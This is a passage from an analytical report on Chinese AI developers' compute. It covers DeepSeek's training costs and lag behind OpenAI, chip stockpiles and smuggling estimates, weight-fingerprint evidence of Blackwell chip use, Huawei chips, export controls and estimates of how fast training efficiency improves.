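This is only about 5% of the chip time that V3 took, but R1 would have been impossible without V3, and together the two cost $5.9 million. The $294,000 also excludes DeepSeek's trial runs with a 30-billion-parameter model on older A100 chips, and the cost table doesn't include the approaches that failed. But for a developer that already has a base model as good as V3, a few hundred thousand dollars is a fair estimate of the cost of repeating the successful runs.

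Reasoning also increases the computation needed to run the model. On a set of competition problems from 2024, R1 solved 61.8% with an average of 8,793 tokens of thinking per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with 711 tokens. A follower can therefore have enough chips to train a reasoning model long before it has enough to offer the model to millions of users.

### How far R1 trailed o1

R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, compared with 79.2% for a version of o1 that OpenAI dated 17 December 2024, about a month before R1's release. R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1 in September. OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it, so both intervals understate DeepSeek's lag.

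How close R1 came to o1 depends on the test. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics and nearly matched it in programming contests, but on a test of obscure facts it answered 30.1% of questions correctly, compared with 47.0% for o1. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after R1 was trained, it scored 75% to o1's 80%. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) combined several reasoning tests into one score, on which R1 was 12.1 points behind o1. DeepSeek had reproduced the method within four months of o1's debut, but it took eight and a half months to close that gap, with an updated R1 in May 2025.

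### What DeepSeek saved by coming second

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, including its base model, V3, and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The R1 estimate is solid, because V3 took 3.3 to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and R1's additional 147,000 GPU hours would add less than 2 × 10²³ even at the speed of pretraining. The guess for o1 is far weaker. It assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training, and OpenAI has published no figures to check it against.

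Even if the tenfold ratio is right, it is weak evidence of how much coming second helps. Nearly all of the compute in both estimates went into the base models, so the ratio mostly compares V3's pretraining with GPT-4o's. Copying saves a follower experiments, which neither estimate includes.

Before o1, a developer considering a large reinforcement learning run had to consider that it might produce nothing. OpenAI's announcement removed much of that risk, and its charts showed that results would keep improving with more training. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners ran soon after the first runner did.

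Even after OpenAI's success, DeepSeek had to work out which method to use. It tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, but found it hard to define a step or to judge whether one was correct. It also tried having the model explore many partial answers through tree search, a technique used by programs that play Go. But text has far too many possible continuations, and DeepSeek could not train a good enough model to guide the search. Public clues may even have been misleading, since Cloutier and colleagues count OpenAI's earlier paper on rewarding individual steps among the signs that OpenAI was working on reasoning.

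DeepSeek may also have been close to the method already. It had GRPO, and *DeepSeek-R1* does not make clear whether the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B came before o1's announcement. If it did, R1 was partly an independent discovery, and the speed of its development is weaker evidence of how quickly followers can copy.

Attempts to measure the saving have been inconclusive. Companies that can learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research compute on final training runs. When Epoch AI compared three companies, MiniMax fitted this pattern but Zhipu AI did not.

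A clearer case of reproduction comes from biology. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a major competition in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. DeepMind published the exact architecture and training methods on the same day the team's paper came out. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on the competition's proteins and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, and Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half the compute. The team achieved most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the ten points it missed were a large part of what made AlphaFold 2 remarkable.

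### How methods spread between laboratories

Developers can infer a lot from a competitor's products, announcements and hiring, in addition to what they learn from publications, new staff and talk between researchers. Cloutier and colleagues mention OpenAI's recruitment of Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing AI, as another early sign of the company's interest in reasoning.

Knowledge also passes from followers to leaders by all of these routes. OpenAI kept o1's method secret, while DeepSeek published R1's weights, its algorithm and settings such as the learning rate, so OpenAI could learn much more from DeepSeek's paper than DeepSeek could from OpenAI's announcement. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025) reported that, eight months after R1's release, other researchers were using its methods to improve existing models and extending them beyond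 mathematics and programming. Staff also move in both directions. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Leaders may also copy faster. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. For these reasons, Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. However, a follower that only wants to match o1 doesn't need an advantage over OpenAI.

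Epoch AI also assumes that even a follower who immediately understood a new method would need about three months for a new training run, and the leaders would advance in that time. R1 was faster because the V3 base model already existed and the reasoning stage took less than two weeks. A method that changes pretraining would require a new base model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag of the best open models at four months in the first part of 2026. Three months of training would leave only one month to work out what the leader had done, so followers are probably adding new post-training to existing base models or starting work before the leader's release.

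### If the leaders stopped publishing or releasing

If the leading developers stopped publishing their methods, little would change at first, since OpenAI published almost nothing about how it trained o1 and several others still released reasoning models within months. Withholding the models would matter more. If OpenAI had used o1 only internally and in secret, DeepSeek would have had no scores to aim for and no proof that a large reinforcement learning run was worth the money. Followers would still have learned something from rumours and departing staff, but they would have had to run more of the failed experiments themselves.

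Secrecy of this kind would slow followers while the leaders kept advancing. If the leaders agreed to halt, they would have no new methods to hide, and the old ones would remain public. Anyone with a strong base model could still train it to reason by following DeepSeek's paper, and developers outside the agreement could keep copying each other.

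## How many chips the Chinese developers really had

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips and R1 on 512, but it owned many more. The total matters because developers also need chips to run experiments and serve users. If Chinese developers had more chips than outsiders believed, computing power explains part of the success that observers credited to efficiency.

### DeepSeek's own stock

DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that uses AI to trade. By mid-2022, before the first American restrictions, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the best available at the time, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Only four other companies in China, all large technology firms, had as many.

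DeepSeek could buy H800s because the first restrictions, in October 2022, covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and link speed, so Nvidia could comply just by slowing the links. It could do this on a finished A100 by blowing tiny fuses on the chip, and the H800 needed only minor re-engineering, though officials had expected a new chip for China to take years. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood its mistake by December 2022, but it did not ban the H800 until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion that year, though this includes some chips that have little to do with AI.

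Nvidia then offered China the H20. It has about 15% of the H100's computing power, according to RAND, but its memory is fast enough to make it useful for running models. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the United States restricted them too in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Together, those H20s had about as much computing power as 220,000 H100s.

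The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's stock comes from SemiAnalysis, which cited anonymous industry sources in early 2025. CSIS reports the estimate as 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 A100s, in servers that cost $1.63 billion. The H20s would have the computing power of only about 4,500 H100s, and an A100 has about a third of an H100's, so the whole stock would be equivalent to roughly 28,000 H100s. V3's final run would have occupied about 7% of it for eight weeks. RAND says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each had access to hundreds of thousands of advanced chips at the time. DeepSeek therefore had more than 2,000 chips, but was far behind the leaders even if SemiAnalysis was right.

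The H100s are the most disputed part of the estimate, because Nvidia could never legally sell them in China and DeepSeek would have had a motive to hide them. V3's elaborate workarounds for slow links between chips are good evidence that DeepSeek had many H800s and trained V3 on them, but they do not rule out that it had H100s too.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 had the computing power of 660,000 H100s, about a third of the country's total. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

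The estimate combines two methods. The first starts with chips that went missing on their way to legitimate buyers. Indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 cover the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s, and two cases make up nearly 90% of that. American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, appeared to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling to reach about 530,000. The second method multiplies the number of resellers in China by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

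Both methods rely on guesses. The most important guess is that investigators detect about a quarter of the smuggling, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

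These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies use abroad. When Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026, American rules generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips in foreign data centres. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home. On 16 November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*.

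### Traces of Blackwell chips in published weights

Until November 2026, the public evidence about which chips a Chinese model used came from its developers, American officials or anonymous sources. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, then found a way to get evidence from the models themselves. He describes it in the nonprofit's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*.

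Before training starts, software sets the network's weights to random numbers. A formula generates them from a starting number called the seed, and the chip divides the work among many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processor cores the chip has, so the same seed produces a different arrangement of numbers on different chips. Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H800, have 132 cores. Blackwell, the next generation, has 148 in the B200 and B300 and 152 in the GB200 and GB300. Training changes the weights but leaves faint traces of their starting values. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and arrangement to find the one that best matched those traces.

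He found matches with Blackwell in six models from four companies. Nvidia needs an American licence to export these chips to China, and nobody has reported that it got one. The table leaves out the sixth model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1-Pro, which has the same seed as K3 and may be the same model with more post-training.

| Model matching Blackwell | Released | Developer's last model matching Hopper | Estimated Blackwell chips for the run |
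|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | V3 (December 2024) | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | V3 (December 2024) | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | M2.7 (April 2026) | 500–600 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | July 2026 | K2.5 (January 2026) | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) | 1,100–1,650 |

The matches are very unlikely to be coincidences. Sigma measures how far a result departs from what chance would produce. The best accidental match in 6 trillion attempts should reach about 8 sigma, but the six models scored between 49 and 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but they fall under the same export restrictions. DePue ruled out these chips for V4-Flash and considers them very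 unlikely for the others.

The study shows which chips created the model's starting values, but not which chips trained it. Creating those values is a tiny fraction of the work, so a developer could in principle do it on a few Blackwell chips and train the model on something else. That would be odd, since training software normally creates the values on the same chips that do the training. A bigger gap in the evidence is where the chips were. They could have been in Malaysia, and DeepSeek could have rented them legally.

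The chip counts in the table are rougher than the matches. They depend on the chips having run the training, at 35% of peak speed and usually for two to three months. For V4-Pro, the plausible range is 750 to 6,000 chips. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 that DeepSeek disclosed.

Training V4 on Blackwell chips would not make it less efficient in the sense used here, since its pretraining compute is the same on any chip. But V4 would then no longer be an example of what a developer can do with second-rate hardware.

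V4-Pro's cluster of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells would have the computing power of 5,000 to 6,000 H100s, less than 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate for the computing power of smuggled chips. Even if the authorities had stopped 90% of the smuggling, enough chips would still have arrived for ten such clusters. Export controls can reduce a country's total computing power much more easily than they can prevent a single training run of this size.

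### The gap in spending

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and a third of China's. China therefore had about 9% of the world total, including smuggled chips, and this was split among many companies.

The gap between individual developers can be just as wide. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI together, and Epoch AI finds an even wider gap for OpenAI. But MiniMax and Zhipu are start-ups, and China's largest technology companies can spend far more. The Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was having about 36,000 Blackwell chips installed in Malaysia for more than $2.5 billion. That is roughly fifteen times the number of chips V4-Pro would have needed.

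DePue calculates that at about $70,000 per chip, the price implied by the ByteDance deal, the largest cluster in the table would cost $150–200 million and all five together more than half a billion. These are purchase prices for whole clusters, while the $5.6 million for V3 was eight weeks' rent, so the figures are not comparable. But the cluster prices show that the Chinese start-ups now need a lot of money for a single run, even with efficient models.

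Epoch AI tentatively believes that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers had not changed much by April 2026, which would explain why the lag in capabilities had not either. It expected little narrowing over the next two or three years, because American companies are building huge data centres while export controls and weak domestic chip production hold China back.

### Training on Huawei chips

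Huawei's Ascend chips are China's main alternative to Nvidia's. They are already good enough for running models. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek serves V4.1 Flash on them and has released the code it uses. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and one failure can hold up the rest. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model. The Blackwell match suggests that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia to pretrain V4. James's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (2026) reports that a Huawei-led team later post-trained V4-Pro on 1,000 Ascend chips.

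A leaked transcript from July 2026 gives a rare figure for DeepSeek's chip supply. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei Ascend chips, which he equated to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for running models, but estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Ascends in training. For training, then, DeepSeek's allocation is equivalent to 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s. That is nearly enough to produce another V4-Pro if DeepSeek uses the chips for nothing else.

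The strongest evidence that Chinese chips can handle a large pretraining run comes from the delivery company Meituan, which trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic chips without having to return to an earlier state of the model. Cunningham puts the compute at 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as V4-Pro's, and estimates that the run took 1.7 million chip-days on chips similar to Huawei's older Ascend 910B. The cluster that DePue estimates for V4-Pro would have used 120,000 to 225,000 chip-days. Both figures rest on assumptions about how well the developers used their chips, but they again suggest a ratio of about ten to one. LongCat performs well below the frontier, so it doesn't show that a run on domestic chips can produce a leading model.

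A developer can make up for weak chips by using ten times as many, if it can get them. In 2025 SemiAnalysis projected that China's leading memory maker, CXMT, would produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to The Decoder. For training, those chips would be equivalent to perhaps 25,000 to 37,500 GB300s, about the size of ByteDance's order in Malaysia. The projection excludes the foreign memory that Chinese companies had stockpiled before the United States restricted it in December 2024.

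DeepSeek still plans to switch to training on domestic chips. Liang told investors that this is a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly intends to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. They say the two companies are working together because Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove its chips and DeepSeek can't buy the computing power it needs.

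### Did the export controls fail?

One reading of DeepSeek's success is that efficient training made up for the chips that export controls denied it. A stronger version is that the controls backfired, because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to find savings that richer competitors had missed. V3 gives this view some support. Smuggled chips can't explain its elevenfold saving over Llama 3.1, which came from a design that needs less arithmetic.

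The other reading is that the controls hurt, and that gaps in them explain part of the success. DeepSeek bought its A100s before the rules existed and its H800s while a mistake in the rules made them legal. Chips stay useful for years, so a ban takes a long time to have its full effect. Liang has called the embargo on high-end chips DeepSeek's main constraint. RAND's Lin and Heim also reject the idea that scarcity helps. They argue that well-funded American companies work on efficiency too, and that the poorest start-ups would be leading the field if having less compute led to better innovation.

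If efficiency can make up for having fewer chips, Chinese developers should have little reason to pay extra for banned ones, and their lag should stay about the same when the supply tightens. If a lack of chips is holding them back, they should go to great trouble and expense to get more, and fall further behind when they can't.

Their behaviour so far fits the second prediction much better. Smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and four developers appear to have moved to Blackwell within months of one another. This does not prove that they would have fallen behind without Blackwell. The newest models that DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi still match Hopper, so comparing these companies' progress with that of the Blackwell users will help show whether developers fall behind without the newer chips.

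A more direct test began with the tighter American rules of November 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, chips may not be the only reason, because American companies are also trying to stop distillation. DeepSeek's V5 may be easier to interpret. If DeepSeek trains it on Huawei chips, on schedule and close to the frontier, the controls will have raised the company's costs without holding it back much. A long delay, or a quiet return to Nvidia, would suggest that the controls still work.

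## How fast training efficiency improves, and whom it helps most

A shortage of chips limits how much compute a follower can use, but the compute needed to reach any given capability falls every year as algorithms and data improve. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present level in one year if that requirement fell tenfold a year, but would need almost six years if it fell by a third a year. Published estimates span this range and extend beyond it, partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things.

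### Measuring a falling requirement

The most direct way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and see how quickly that minimum falls. The result often depends on a handful of models. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that if this pace held for a year, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

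Researchers can instead fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. This uses more of the data, but they have to assume how compute and release date combine to produce capability. A third approach is to train old and new designs side by side, which gives the cleanest comparison but costs too much at the scale of frontier models.

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, they statistically analyzed over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. They estimate that the compute needed to predict the text equally well halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year, usually rounded to three. Growth in compute contributed even more to progress over the period than better methods did.

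The calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, its lead author, now calls this clearly false and cites a critique by Parker Whitfill, who argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The estimate also covers only pretraining, and only the period before reasoning models appeared.

### Newer estimates

Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 38 tests and 179 models on a single scale. Their method gives each model a capability and each test a difficulty, and chooses the numbers that best reproduce the known scores. They then related capability to training compute F:

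capability = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in the same generation share a training recipe. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

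This result is very sensitive to k. The Llama 2 models alone imply a 4-fold gain per year and the Llama 3.1 models a 20-fold gain, and the full uncertainty range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. Methods shared across the field improved 7.5-fold between the first and last of their three periods. The midpoints of those two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year. But all the gain came between the first and second periods. The study left out reasoning models, which may explain why progress seems to stop just as developers turned to them.

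The highest estimates come from the direct method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute needed to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median gain was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was 57-fold, but results for individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. One critic called the method unreliable because of this spread, but still predicted that the compute needed to match a DeepSeek model of September 2025 would fall about thirteenfold within a year. These figures include post-training and the benefit of learning from stronger models, so they can be much higher than estimates for pretraining alone.

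The lowest estimate comes from controlled experiments. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined published training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained small models on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Over the six years, newer data cut the compute needed 12-fold and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together, the improvements came to 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han say this estimate may be too low for the frontier because their models were tiny, their tests were easy, and they left out synthetic data and companies' private data.

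Several estimates put efficiency gains at around three- or fourfold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement means little, because some measure the efficiency of training and others the efficiency of running a model. The largest gap in the evidence is post-training, because developers publish little about the compute they use for it. Yet Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

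Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves tenfold a year across all training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. He admits that this seems hard to believe. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a lot in common with its design, yet at that rate it would have to be about a million times as efficient. He suspects that better data and larger training runs explain much of the difference.

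### Gains that grow with scale

An improvement that saves half the compute in a small training run may save far more in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by undoing well-known improvements and measuring how much more compute a model then needed. Most of the changes individually saved less than half the compute. Together they reduced compute 7.9-fold at small scale, compared with 21.7-fold if their separate savings are multiplied. Even after adding gains reported by others, the researchers could explain less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold improvement implied by the 2024 estimate.

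They found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy prediction target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to about 10²² FLOP, the scale of training runs in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving.

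A second change also saved more compute in larger runs. Developers had been following advice from 2020 to use most of their extra compute for bigger models, until DeepMind showed in 2022 that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this cut the compute needed by another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. Everything else they counted cut it by a factor of 2.6. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the two big changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

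Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation assumes that the trend holds over a more than 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study also ends in 2023, and its estimate that mixtures of experts halve the compute needed comes from other research. DeepSeek's V3 needed one-eleventh as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, so either newer versions of that design save more or DeepSeek's data accounted for part of the saving.

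Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped large developers more than small ones. Judging by their figures, this matters less for a follower like DeepSeek than for a university. They put the total gain at 3,360-fold at 2023 scale, but perhaps only 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute makes the gain about 2.3 times larger. Over eleven years, that averages to a 2.1-fold improvement per year at the frontier, 1.9-fold for a developer with a tenth of the frontier's compute, and 1.3-fold for one with a millionth.

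Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection, by contrast, may help small models most, because they have little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large model can learn from almost everything.

Scale dependence could matter more if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them, so capabilities eventually stagnate without more compute. But it also suggests that researchers may have found improvements for large training runs because their employers kept building larger ones. If compute were fixed, they might look for improvements that don't depend on larger runs.

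### How long a tenfold shortage lasts

Suppose the leader has just reached some capability with C FLOP, and a follower can afford only C/k. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the same capability takes C/gᵗ FLOP after t years. The follower can match it when

C/gᵗ = C/k, so gᵗ = k and t = ln k / ln g

For a tenfold gap and a threefold yearly gain, this gives the 2.1 years of the earlier example.

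| Yearly gain (g) | A similar estimate | Years to catch up with 1/10 of the compute | With 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Patel and Han | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | Ho and colleagues (2025) | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | 0.8 | 1.5 |

Because of the logarithm, the disagreement among the high estimates matters much less than it seems. Doubling the yearly gain from 10-fold to 20-fold lets the follower succeed less than three months sooner, while doubling it from 1.5-fold to 3-fold lets it succeed more than three and a half years sooner. The follower's timing therefore depends heavily on whether the slow progress that Patel and Han measured in small models also applies to large ones.

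The formula assumes that the follower's compute stays fixed. If that compute grows by a factor of h each year, the wait becomes ln k / ln(gh). Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, so h is about 1.4 even on a constant budget. With a threefold efficiency gain, the wait then falls from 2.1 years to 1.6, counting only the final training run.

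Pilz and colleagues illustrate this access effect with a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, who reach a new capability in that order. If training efficiency triples each year, an individual with a ten-thousandth of the investor's compute would reach it 8.4 years after the investor, or later if small training runs benefit less. In a real case, GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price.

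The effect also applies to dangerous capabilities, which Pilz and colleagues expect to appear first in the largest developers' models and then spread. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that if governments restrict training runs above a certain amount of compute, they would have to keep lowering the limit as efficiency improves to cover the same capabilities.

### Why the frontier stays ahead

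The performance effect, the leader's own gain from better methods, keeps it ahead. Suppose both developers gain efficiency at the same rate g, while the leader's compute grows by a factor of s each year and the follower's by h. After t years, the ratio between their effective compute is

k(sg)ᵗ / (hg)ᵗ = k(s/h)ᵗ

The efficiency gain cancels out, however large it is, so only growth in physical compute changes the gap. The leaders have been adding compute quickly. Anthropic's spending on it is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bengio and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year. DeepSeek's pretraining compute grew only about 2.3-fold a year between V3 and V4-Pro.

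If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's 2.3-fold, a tenfold gap becomes 17-fold after one year and 30-fold after two. If training efficiency also triples each year, the follower reaches each new capability level sooner than it otherwise would, but its lag still grows from 1.2 years to 1.8 over the same two years.

Leaders can widen the gap further by keeping discoveries to themselves. Pilz and colleagues contrast OpenAI's detailed paper on GPT-2 with its report on GPT-4, which disclosed almost nothing about the methods. In a market such as financial trading, even a small lead can be worth a lot, because the profit goes to whoever is slightly better.

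Whether a growing compute gap leads to a growing gap in usefulness depends on the task. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any measure with an upper limit, a developer on a fixed budget eventually converges with one whose budget keeps growing exponentially. On a test scored from 0 to 100%, for example, both developers' models end up close to 100%. On a measure without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete, the gap usually persists.

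As two models improve, the difference between their error rates can shrink while the ratio stays the same. Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times as much compute. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the leader's compute makes about 43% more errors. If the leader fails on 20% of tasks, the follower fails on about 29%. When the leader fails on 1%, the follower fails on 1.4%. The difference has shrunk from nine percentage points to less than half a point, which hardly matters to someone who checks every answer. But for a long job that a single mistake can ruin, the leader's model is as far ahead as before, because the follower still makes about 43% more errors.

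### Does scarcity make developers more efficient?

Gains that both sides share cannot close the gap, so a follower has to improve in ways the leader does not. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that chip scarcity was driving such improvements in China, and that export controls might therefore be speeding up the country's progress.

Developers short of compute plausibly have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, as Epoch AI says in its essay on the tenfold gap. A leader whose training runs are ten times larger also loses ten times as much when such an idea fails, so it may prefer proven methods.

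Ho nevertheless thinks the leaders are more likely to find efficiency gains first. They can run more experiments, pay higher salaries, and test ideas at scales where the results are more reliable. The Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. This record is some evidence for Ho's view, but it reflects who makes famous discoveries more than who trains models most efficiently.

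Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, praised DeepSeek's engineering in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) but argued that V3 was not an exceptional advance, because its cost was about what the usual trend predicted. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models by a factor of two in compute. On those assumptions, he said, V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier.

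Amodei's claim that V3 was on trend can be partly checked. He says that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, as he guesses, they fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over seven to ten months. Doubling this to allow for V3's weaker performance gives an expected saving of 4.5- to 6.3-fold, somewhat less than his eightfold figure. V3's $5.6 million run is then exactly on trend if Sonnet cost $25–35 million, which fits "a few $10M's". The 2024 estimate of a threefold yearly fall would put Sonnet's cost at $21–28 million instead, so his conclusion does not depend much on his guess about the yearly rate.

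Amodei's claim that V3 was on the trend depends on his judgement that it was worse than Sonnet. If the two models were equally good, V3 would be on his trend only if Sonnet had cost about $12–18 million. Sonnet probably cost more, which would put V3 ahead of the trend. The models performed similarly in DeepSeek's own tests, but Amodei said that Sonnet remained much better at real-world programming. He had reasons to play down V3, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he wrote his essay to defend stricter export controls. Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost. Still, given these numbers, it is hard to argue that a shortage of chips gave DeepSeek a large efficiency lead over the best American developers.

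### Can efficiency make up for a tenfold gap?

Epoch AI tests whether a gain helps followers more than leaders. For a moving frontier, that test follows from the formula above. How much developers differ in efficiency remains uncertain.

Mertens and colleagues found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same performance. Even within a single company, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. A tenfold difference is therefore possible, but the most extreme cases involve small models. Microsoft, which ranked just behind Nvidia at the top, trained its small Phi models largely on synthetic data, so part of its apparent efficiency came from larger models whose compute the comparison doesn't include.

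Small models also account for the fastest falls in required compute. To score a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guessing, the major developers needed 50 times less compute by the end of the period than in early 2023. With smaller developers included, the fall was almost 8,000-fold. The 50-fold figure compares an older Google model with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model, so it too leaves out some of the compute.

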